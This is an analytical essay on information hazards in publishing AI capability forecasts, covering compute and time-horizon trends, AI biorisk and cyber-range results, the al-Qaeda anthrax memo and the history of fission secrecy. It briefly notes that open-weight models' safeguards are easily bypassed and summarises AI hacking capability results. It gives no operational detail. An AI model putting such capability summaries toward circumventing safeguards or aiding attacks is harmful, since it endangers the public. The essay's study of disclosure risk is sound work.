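# Information hazards in publishing AI capability forecasts and trend research

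## What is published about AI progress, and what an information hazard is

AI capability forecasting is the attempt to estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Much of its evidence comes from trend research, which measures how much computing power developers buy, how well their models perform, and how quickly both change. Companies, non-profit institutes and independent writers publish both kinds of work, and their readers include legislators, investors, journalists and the developers themselves. Some researchers worry that a company that learns that powerful AI is close, or that a particular method works well, may spend more and move faster. Publication would then have hastened a danger that the author meant only to describe. This kind of risk is usually called an information hazard.

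Most of this work concerns large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it. Developers train such a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns only to predict what comes next, and the result is called a base model. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, which teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic (where Kaplan is chief science officer), that trains the most capable models. A follower is a developer trying to catch up to the frontier.

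### Five kinds of publication

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revises its timelines several times a year. In November, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather replace all its human researchers with it than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Such estimates can change considerably within months. Three months earlier, the group's most bullish member had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%. In the spring, Kokotajlo, Lifland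 and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding, a lesser milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Performance usually means pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a test passage, the model assigns a probability to the fragment of text that actually comes next. Loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better on both measures.

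Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and notes that labs rarely share the figures. OpenAI published its own on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki also linked points on the scale to abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki's chart plots loss against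 date, so a scaling law would help to explain it, but it is not a scaling law itself.

Compute trend data track the computing power behind AI, chiefly training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators are interested in training compute because they can use it to set a compute threshold, an amount above which a legal duty applies. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2025 AI Index found the training compute of notable models was doubling about every five months. Epoch AI, a research group that specialises in such trends, also counts AI chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates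 that the capacity manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Some of these series concern named companies and countries. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, tracks it from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a map of chip imports that shows 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China.

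A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, including dangerous things. One widely cited series comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator, which measures models by their time horizon: the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. For most tasks, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning or security to attempt the work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve. With *t* for the human time, the curve has the form

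probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*)),

where *a* and *b* are constants for the model in question. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses one half, which happens when log *t* = *a*/*b*. The 80% horizon is shorter, since a model is more reliable on easier work.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can handle, when those tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. People often misread it as meaning that the model can work unattended for two hours, or do whatever an office worker does in that time. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in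 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

Measured time horizons have still risen quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) reported a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for the best models and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR published a revised measurement, with longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon has reached about a working week and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. AI performance lags on work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue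 on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Other authors forecast that one specific dangerous capability is near. A prominent example in late 2026 is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even faster. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. On 9 November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation left perhaps less than a year before full RSI. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published their new timeline and named METR's assessment as the biggest influence on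 it.

### Bostrom's definition

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives the standard definition of an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, where the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A lab's unpublished research can therefore be an information hazard if somebody may leak or steal it, and a publication can be hazardous even if no harm follows. Even when information is hazardous, Bostrom thinks that in many cases "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information so often outweigh its harms.

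Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by how the information travels, and four of the modes bear on AI forecasts.

A data hazard is a risk posed by specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The AI equivalent would be the exact recipe for a training run. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public material from METR's assessment, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the material was confidential and might help rival developers move faster.

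An idea hazard is a general idea that can cause harm even without the details needed to carry it out. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom adds that showing something is possible can make others more likely to imitate it, which is known as the demonstration effect. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security patches that users had not yet received. A reader of that summary gets no attack code but learns that the approach works and roughly what it costs.

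An attention hazard is the added risk from drawing attention to an idea or fact that is already known. Bostrom observes that someone who wants to do harm must search among countless possible methods, and that discussing the most potent ones shortens the search. A signalling hazard comes from what a communication reveals about its sender. In Bostrom's example, serious academics may avoid a topic that cranks like in order to protect their reputations. In the AI industry, rivals could infer that a lab is confident from its decision to publish a steep curve, or infer that whatever it redacts is valuable.

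Bostrom also sorts hazards by the harm they do, and his distinction between competitiveness and development hazards matters a great deal for AI. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that information strengthens a rival and so weakens one's own position. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field brings harmful capabilities, whoever the competitors are. Pachocki describes a competitiveness hazard when he concedes that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". If a competitor used the figures only to win customers from OpenAI, the loss would be OpenAI's, but the public has reason to worry if the competitor's gain also makes AI as a whole more dangerous.

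### Can a forecast be true?

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard deliberately excludes false information. A false forecast can still do a lot of damage, since it might set off a race towards something that is decades away or persuade a government that it has time to spare. But the way to deal with an error is to correct it, rather than to use the delay, omission or restricted access that suit a true but dangerous fact.

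Published forecasts of AI have erred in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts had made the same error to a somewhat lesser degree. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only by a little. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated time horizons are too long. At 80% success, they are 33 times longer than the tasks models manage inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google. The two criticisms may be compatible, since models can improve faster than expected on tests and still perform worse than expected in the workplace.

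A probabilistic forecast fits the definition awkwardly. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, a new model's time horizon had been measured at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra called the forecast much too conservative, but it was not false. If the working week that Faisal reports means about 40 hours, it matches Cotra's 80th percentile, and the forecast gave results at least that high a one in five chance.

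Such a forecast combines observations, like measured horizons or chip sales, with a judgement that turns them into a probability. The observations are either true or false, and they can be information hazards whether or not the prediction comes true. The judgement is informative, and so possibly hazardous in Bostrom's sense, to the extent that it brings readers' expectations closer to what the best evidence supports. If it misleads them, any harm comes from error. Forecasters seldom know in advance which effect their judgement will have, so anyone deciding whether to publish has to consider both.

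### The argument against publishing

The case against publishing has four premises:

1. A reader learns something new from the publication.
2. The reader acts on it.
3. The action makes AI development faster or more dangerous.
4. The harm exceeds the benefit.

Any of them can fail while the others hold, and the reception of OpenAI's loss record illustrates several of these failures. Readers disagree about whether they learned anything from it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the record as rare information from a closed lab, but it supported something Raschka already considered a fact. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replied to Cotra and Denain that public knowledge largely explained the sudden improvement, since OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of research at once. The same information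 may still be new to other readers.

A reader may also learn something without acting differently. For example, a lab that already spends every dollar it can raise can't spend more in response to a new forecast. Or the reader may act more cautiously, as Lifland and colleagues did when they urged an industry-wide pause based on METR's assessment.

The claim about speed concerns acceleration, which in this debate means powerful AI arriving sooner than it would have without the publication. (METR's title uses the word differently, for research that is getting faster at one company.) Development can also become more dangerous without speeding up, for instance if rivals neglect safety to keep up with each other. How strong that temptation is depends partly on decisiveness, the term used in models of such races for how much a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. Delay can also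 be dangerous, because it may leave an overhang, meaning progress that could easily be made but hasn't been, and that may later come suddenly.

Pachocki grants that competitors gain something from publication but thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. A private memo cannot create the common knowledge that such measures may need, in which everyone knows a fact, knows that others know it, and so on.

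Publication makes development faster or more dangerous only if the first three premises all hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each had an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of this outcome would be one in eight. That doesn't show that publication is safe, since the harm might be enormous. But the benefits depend on a similar chain of premises, because a legislator also has to learn something and act on it.

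The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an action to be taken too often when any one of several well-meaning people can take it. It applies to publishing when several groups hold the same finding, because any of them can publish it alone. Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different levels of detail. For example, METR's researchers saw the confidential evidence at Anthropic, while the public received their main conclusions and a table of what they could and could not discuss.

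## Harm from drawing attention to what is already known

Most of what forecasters write about dangerous uses of AI is already public in some form. Bostrom argues that repeating such information can still do harm, because public concern can shorten an attacker's search for a method. If experts concentrate on defending against viral attacks, an adversary may infer that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. Defenders' conclusions become more useful to attackers as defenders get better at identifying their own worst weaknesses.

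Suppose only one of 100 possible methods would work for a certain group, and the group investigates them in random order. On average, it will have to investigate about 50 to find the one that works. If public warnings narrow the list to five methods, including the right one, the average falls to three. This greatly reduces the group's total work if most of the effort goes into investigating methods, but only slightly if carrying out the method is much harder than choosing it.

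### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known evidence for the search argument comes from al-Qaeda. After the US-led invasion of Afghanistan, Alan Cullison of the Wall Street Journal bought two computers in Kabul that the seller claimed came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The files included a message to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological weapons and wrote that his side had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". He meant the enemy's frequent warnings that such weapons were simple to make.

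Al-Zawahiri didn't specify which warnings. Pita and Gunaratna suggest he meant a November 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the sugar allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

This is unusually good evidence in one respect, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and described the mechanism in Bostrom's argument 12 years before Bostrom published it. It is much weaker evidence that Western warnings created al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced that interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda's formal structure had included a committee on weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s. Harmouch (2026)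 attributes the work to a longstanding ambition and notes that the group's leaders regarded acquiring these weapons as an obligation.

These accounts may all be correct, because a group can want terrible weapons for its own reasons and still learn from its enemies which kind to look into. That is enough for the search argument, which concerns the choice of method rather than the wish to do harm. Al-Zawahiri may also have exaggerated, since his message was meant to win Atif's support for a project.

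The warnings also seem to have directed al-Qaeda towards a weapon it couldn't make. The programme started in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist it recruited never obtained a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to leave the laboratory when the invasion began. Aum Shinrikyo had failed with anthrax too, despite having plenty of money and equipment. However, a US commission concluded in 2005 that al-Qaeda's programme was more advanced than intelligence agencies had first estimated.

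Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, has argued that the danger of bioterrorism was "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" for a decade. The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) endorsed this judgement. If Leitenberg is right, the claim that caught al-Zawahiri's attention was partly false, so it was not an information hazard by Bostrom's definition, and it may have wasted al-Qaeda's time. The memo is therefore decent evidence that warnings can redirect a hostile group, but not that they helped one to succeed.

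### Forecasts that misuse is near

The claim that biological weapons were easy to make impressed al-Zawahiri. A forecast that AI will soon help beginners make them is also a claim about how easy they are to make.

The Forecasting Research Institute published such a forecast in July 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for which it recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models had reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

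A would-be attacker could conclude from the study that AI makes the task much easier. But its headline figures contain no method and don't measure an attacker's chance of success, because the risk of an epidemic also depends on how many people try.

The experts may also have overestimated how much AI helped at the time. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared predictions with the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. Of those with only internet access, 6.6% completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models, and the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12% without language models and 27% with them. Virologists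 were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. After learning the results, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Anyone inspired by the earlier forecast to attempt something in mid-2025 would probably have been disappointed, much as al-Qaeda was. Publishing the trial may have had the opposite effect to an attention hazard, by making this use of AI look less promising. That effect may not last, because the trial used models from the summer of 2025, which are now well out of date, and the forecasters expected the success rate with AI to reach 11% by 2030. Todd found that forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress.

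The claim that AI makes hacking easy now has much stronger support. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range in every completed run, without human help and without relying on any weakness planted by the designers. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and the test was misconfigured, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with these models.

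This is a measurement, but readers can easily turn it into a forecast. Other bodies have published explicit forecasts. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, and said it was publishing to be transparent with the public and security specialists. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in *Cyber chief* (2026) that there would be AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

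A general forecast of rapid progress is likely to attract investors and engineers instead. They also have to choose among many options, and a forecast that AI will soon do most white-collar work makes AI look like a good choice. Such a forecast could influence many more people than a warning about viruses, because very few readers of the warning want to make a virus, while nearly everyone with capital wants a good return. Each of these people would be doing something legal and perhaps useful, and any harm would come from how much they speed up AI progress together.

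Some publications could give criminals a reason to start using AI and developers a reason to build more of it. For example, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

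### Software flaws and their fixes

Security researchers face a similar problem whenever they find a flaw in software. Their usual solution is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the two publish the flaw and the fix together. Attackers then learn about the flaw, but users can protect themselves on the same day. A deadline discourages the maker from stalling. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software makers, gives them 120 days.

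Even this arrangement creates some attention hazard. In September, the Japanese security journalist 三村 counted 699 undisclosed flaws on the Zero Day Initiative's public list of upcoming advisories (*TrendAI Zero Day Initiative(ZDI)、未公開の脆弱性699件を「Upcoming Advisories」に掲載*, 2026). Some entries for ASUS and NVIDIA had a severity score of 10, the maximum. The list doesn't describe the flaws, but it shows attackers whose products are worth examining.

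AI is making that sort of hint more useful. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details secret protects users less than it used to. Al-Qaeda knew where to look and still failed, but a hacker with a capable agent may need little more than a hint. The agent may not need even that, since nobody told the models in AISI's test where the way in was. If AI takes over the search as well as the attack, human warnings will save attackers less effort than Bostrom's argument implies.

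Coordinating disclosures is also becoming harder. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares October's disclosure of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, to Dan Kaminsky's earlier discovery of a flaw in the internet's address system. Moussouris expects many more disclosures involving several parties, because researchers with AI tools are auditing the same foundational code.

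A forecast of specific misuse can come with a fix, though usually only a partial one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants how both AI and various mitigations would change the risk. On the day AISI published its results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. OpenAI's August warning gave defenders another advantage because it concerned a model that attackers couldn't use yet.

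That advantage doesn't last long. Open-weight models are cheap, and users can easily bypass their safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. AISI cautions that this finding can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that frontier models have made since February. If the same lag applied to the models that solved Zero Energy, anyone could download a comparable model by about mid-2027.

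A fix is much harder to define for a general forecast of rapid progress than for a software flaw. The nearest candidates are regulation, an agreement between labs, or safety research that finishes in time, and no one can deliver those in 120 days. There is also no single maker to notify. Telling a government first would help only if officials could act before publication, and they may be unable to do so until the public shares their concern. Unlike with software, the warning may have to come before the fix, because few people would see any reason to work on a fix without it.

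### Saturation and suppression

Defenders of publication often reply that these topics are already widely covered. Anyone curious about AI hacking in December 2026 could have read OpenAI's warning, the NCSC's prediction and a year of AISI results, so one more report would have added little. This argument is even stronger for general forecasts. Anthropic's investors were already paying for an enormous amount of computing power, so they hardly needed another chart to see that AI was important.

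Bostrom objects that further discussion of a known idea can still draw more attention to it. He suggests that the "buzz" around an idea is one indication of its potential. An adversary who can't judge a method on its merits could count how many experts are worried about it. But one article out of thousands makes little difference to that count, so this is more of a problem for the field than for any single author.

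Whether information is already known depends on the reader and on the level of detail. A specialist may already know everything in a report that would be almost entirely new to an ordinary criminal. The general idea that AI might help with biological weapons is very widely discussed, but a forecast that singled out one neglected kind of attack would save an attacker the work of finding it, even if every fact in the forecast came from published papers. Authors should therefore consider what a poorly informed reader with bad intentions would learn, as well as whether experts already know it.

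Attempts to suppress an idea can backfire. Bostrom points out that an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This is a good argument against withdrawing a forecast that people have already noticed. It is a much weaker argument against quietly deciding not to write a forecast, unless the silence is conspicuous, as physicists' wartime silence about fission was.

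### Telling attention from other causes

The events of 2026 show how hard it is to establish that attention changed anyone's behaviour. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early November experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, a narrower category.

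*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's explanation that attackers could easily get hacking frameworks, originally designed for testing defences, and combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also judged that AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Cheaper tools in the hands of people with the same goals would be enough to explain the rise, without the summer of warnings that someone who accepts the search argument might blame. Attention may still have contributed, since the attackers must have heard about the frameworks somewhere.

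The benefits of warnings are just as hard to demonstrate. Software makers patched a record number of flaws after the June alert, but AI was also helping them find more, and they might have fixed as many without the alert.

Better evidence would come from comparing methods that a warning named with equally feasible ones that it didn't. If attention matters, interest in the named methods should rise more, and the rise should begin at publication, not when a new tool becomes available. Researchers could use the Zero Day Initiative's list to test whether, before anyone has published the details, attackers probe the listed companies' products more than similar products from other companies. AI companies could count requests for help with a particular misuse before and after a prominent warning about it, using an unchanged model. More private messages like al-Zawahiri's would also help, especially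 if they mentioned particular warnings.

For general forecasts, the equivalent evidence would be investors or labs changing their plans soon after a forecast appeared, when there was little other AI news. Such periods are rare. METR's assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz's essay on self-improvement and the AI Futures Project's new timeline all came out within six days in November 2026. An investor who put money into AI the following week could have been responding to any or none of them.

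## Learning that a capability is achievable

A forecast might also speed up AI by convincing a developer that a doubtful project will work. The demonstration effect rests on the view that the most valuable secret about any invention is that it works, and that a capable rival who learns this can figure out the rest. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in 1950 that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it.

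Knowing that something works removes the risk of pursuing the impossible. A team working on an unproven idea can't tell whether a year of failures means it has made mistakes or the idea is hopeless. Once somebody else has succeeded, the team knows it is worth carrying on, and its backers have a reason to keep funding the work.

Doubt that a problem can be solved can discourage people from trying. In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Howlett (2026) reports the mathematician Andrew Sutherland's view that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which reinforces the reputation. AI models seem to respond similarly. When OpenAI gave its model the conjecture in Howlett's title, it instructed the model not to dismiss the problem as unlikely to be solved just because it was still open. The model found a surprisingly short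 proof that mostly combined methods people had already tried.

### An invented example

Suppose a project would cost a company 30 and pay 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If *p* is the probability of success, the average profit is 100*p* − 30, so the project is worth starting only if *p* is above 30%.

| What the company knows | Chance of success | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Its own guess | 20% | −10 |
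| A credible forecast | 40% | 10 |
| A rival's demonstration | 90% | 60 |

The forecast changes the company's decision because the company's first estimate was close to its threshold. If the forecast had raised the estimate from 5% to 25%, the company still wouldn't have started, and if it had raised the estimate from 50% to 70%, the company would have started anyway. But in a large industry, some company is usually near its threshold. If 100 companies had thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a forecast raised all their estimates from 20% to 40%, about 20 more of them would start.

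A demonstration also makes companies more persistent. Suppose a company has four possible methods, all equally likely to work, and at most one does. It tries two and both fail. If it initially put its chance of success at 40%, it should now put it at 25%, and it should give up if trying the other two would cost 30% of what success is worth. If a demonstration had raised its initial estimate to 90%, it should still put its chance at about 82% and keep going.

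However, a demonstration can change the payoff as well as the probability of success. If the rival has captured most of the market, the prize for coming second might be only 30, and the project would then lose 3 on average even with a 90% chance of success. With weapons, the payoff tends to rise, because a country usually wants a bomb more once its enemy has one.

### Fission before Hiroshima

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Physicists in several countries quickly realised that a bomb might be possible if each split atom released enough neutrons to split others. In February 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest keeping any such finding out of the journals.

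Joliot-Curie's group found the neutrons and published in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found them too, and asked an American journal to hold back their papers. Joliot-Curie refused to join them in withholding results, partly because the American press had already received news of related work. The American papers then appeared. On 22 April, the Paris group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split atom, though the true figure is about 2.5. Within days, German physicists were writing to officials in Berlin about the military and industrial uses of fission.

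The neutron count shows almost purely that something can be done, since it suggests that a chain reaction is possible but gives very little information about how to build a bomb. Publishing it probably attracted attention in Berlin. But withholding it in Paris and New York could hardly have kept it secret for long, because Georgy Flyorov and a colleague measured the neutrons in Leningrad that spring, and Joseph Rotblat did so in Warsaw.

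Rotblat's story shows how little one person's silence can achieve. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) report in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that Rotblat vowed to tell no one, although he correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his co-authors say that this triggered Britain's bomb project, which seems too strong, because more of the credit usually goes to a 1940 memorandum in which Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how little uranium a bomb would need.

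Governments also responded to what they thought other governments were doing. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that Werner Heisenberg, a leading German physicist, later attributed the Nazi government's new interest in nuclear physics to concern about an American bomb. But in 1942, German officials concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they kept the programme small. In terms of the example, their estimate rose but stayed below the threshold.

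Soviet leaders were sceptical at first too. In February 1941 the physicist Victor Maslov made a final attempt to persuade the defence commissar to start a military nuclear programme, an idea that leading Moscow scientists had criticised (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Some people in the Soviet Union therefore believed in the idea of a bomb before the country had a programme to build one.

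American physicists had meanwhile adopted the voluntary censorship that Szilard wanted. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how Flyorov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across some recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. This is the best-known case of the signal that Bostrom warns about, in which concealment shows that an idea is valuable. But Flyorov had learned only that the Americans considered a bomb worth attempting. They hadn't yet built one, so his evidence was more like a forecast than a demonstration.

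In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb doubts that the letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet intelligence had also obtained the Maud Report, in which a committee of British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that, until secret reports suggested otherwise, the Soviets had assumed nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future. The Kremlin then chose the physicist Igor Kurchatov to lead an effort to build one.

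The Maud Report was largely a forecast, and it seems to have helped start a weapons programme. It predicted a first bomb at the end of 1943, about a year and a half too early. But the report was secret, and it also estimated the materials, plant and cost, which would have been useful to Soviet physicists whether or not they needed persuading. Its readers also learned that Britain was taking the project seriously. Their response therefore can't be attributed entirely to the claim that a bomb could work.

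### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

Kurchatov's project stayed small for the rest of the war, even though spies, including Alan Nunn May and Klaus Fuchs (Federation of American Scientists, 1994), were supplying it with a great deal of information. By the summer of 1945, Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb. Yet Stalin did not set up a committee to run a crash programme until 20 August, two weeks after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima.

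This is good evidence for a demonstration effect, because in those two weeks the Soviets' willingness to fund a bomb changed much more than their knowledge of how to build one. In the same year, 1994, the Federation of American Scientists made the point in the heading "Bomb's Existence Guaranteed Soviet Progress." But other things changed besides the probability of success. Hiroshima also showed how powerful the bomb was and how much influence it might give the United States, which made having one more valuable. And the end of the war freed people and money for other projects, which made the programme easier to staff and fund.

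The United States itself provided some of the know-how when it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, on 12 August. The report left out the bomb's design but described the main ways of producing uranium and plutonium for it, and identified the ones the Americans had made work on an industrial scale. The Soviets translated it and printed tens of thousands of copies.

The Soviet government had spies in the Manhattan Project, but the Smyth Report was still useful to it, mainly as confirmation and as a textbook. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet programme, worried that the spies' material might be disinformation, and only a few people were allowed to see it. Kurchatov could check this material against the report, and he could give the report to any engineer.

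The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. Hiroshima helps to explain why Stalin ordered a crash programme, but spies and the Smyth Report also helped it move quickly. Bostrom argues that a country already far superior in conventional weapons may be unwise to rush to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could have done so, since they are likely to copy it. His argument is mainly about building a technology, and a forecaster who writes about a bomb that already exists can reveal much less.

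### Reasoning models after o1

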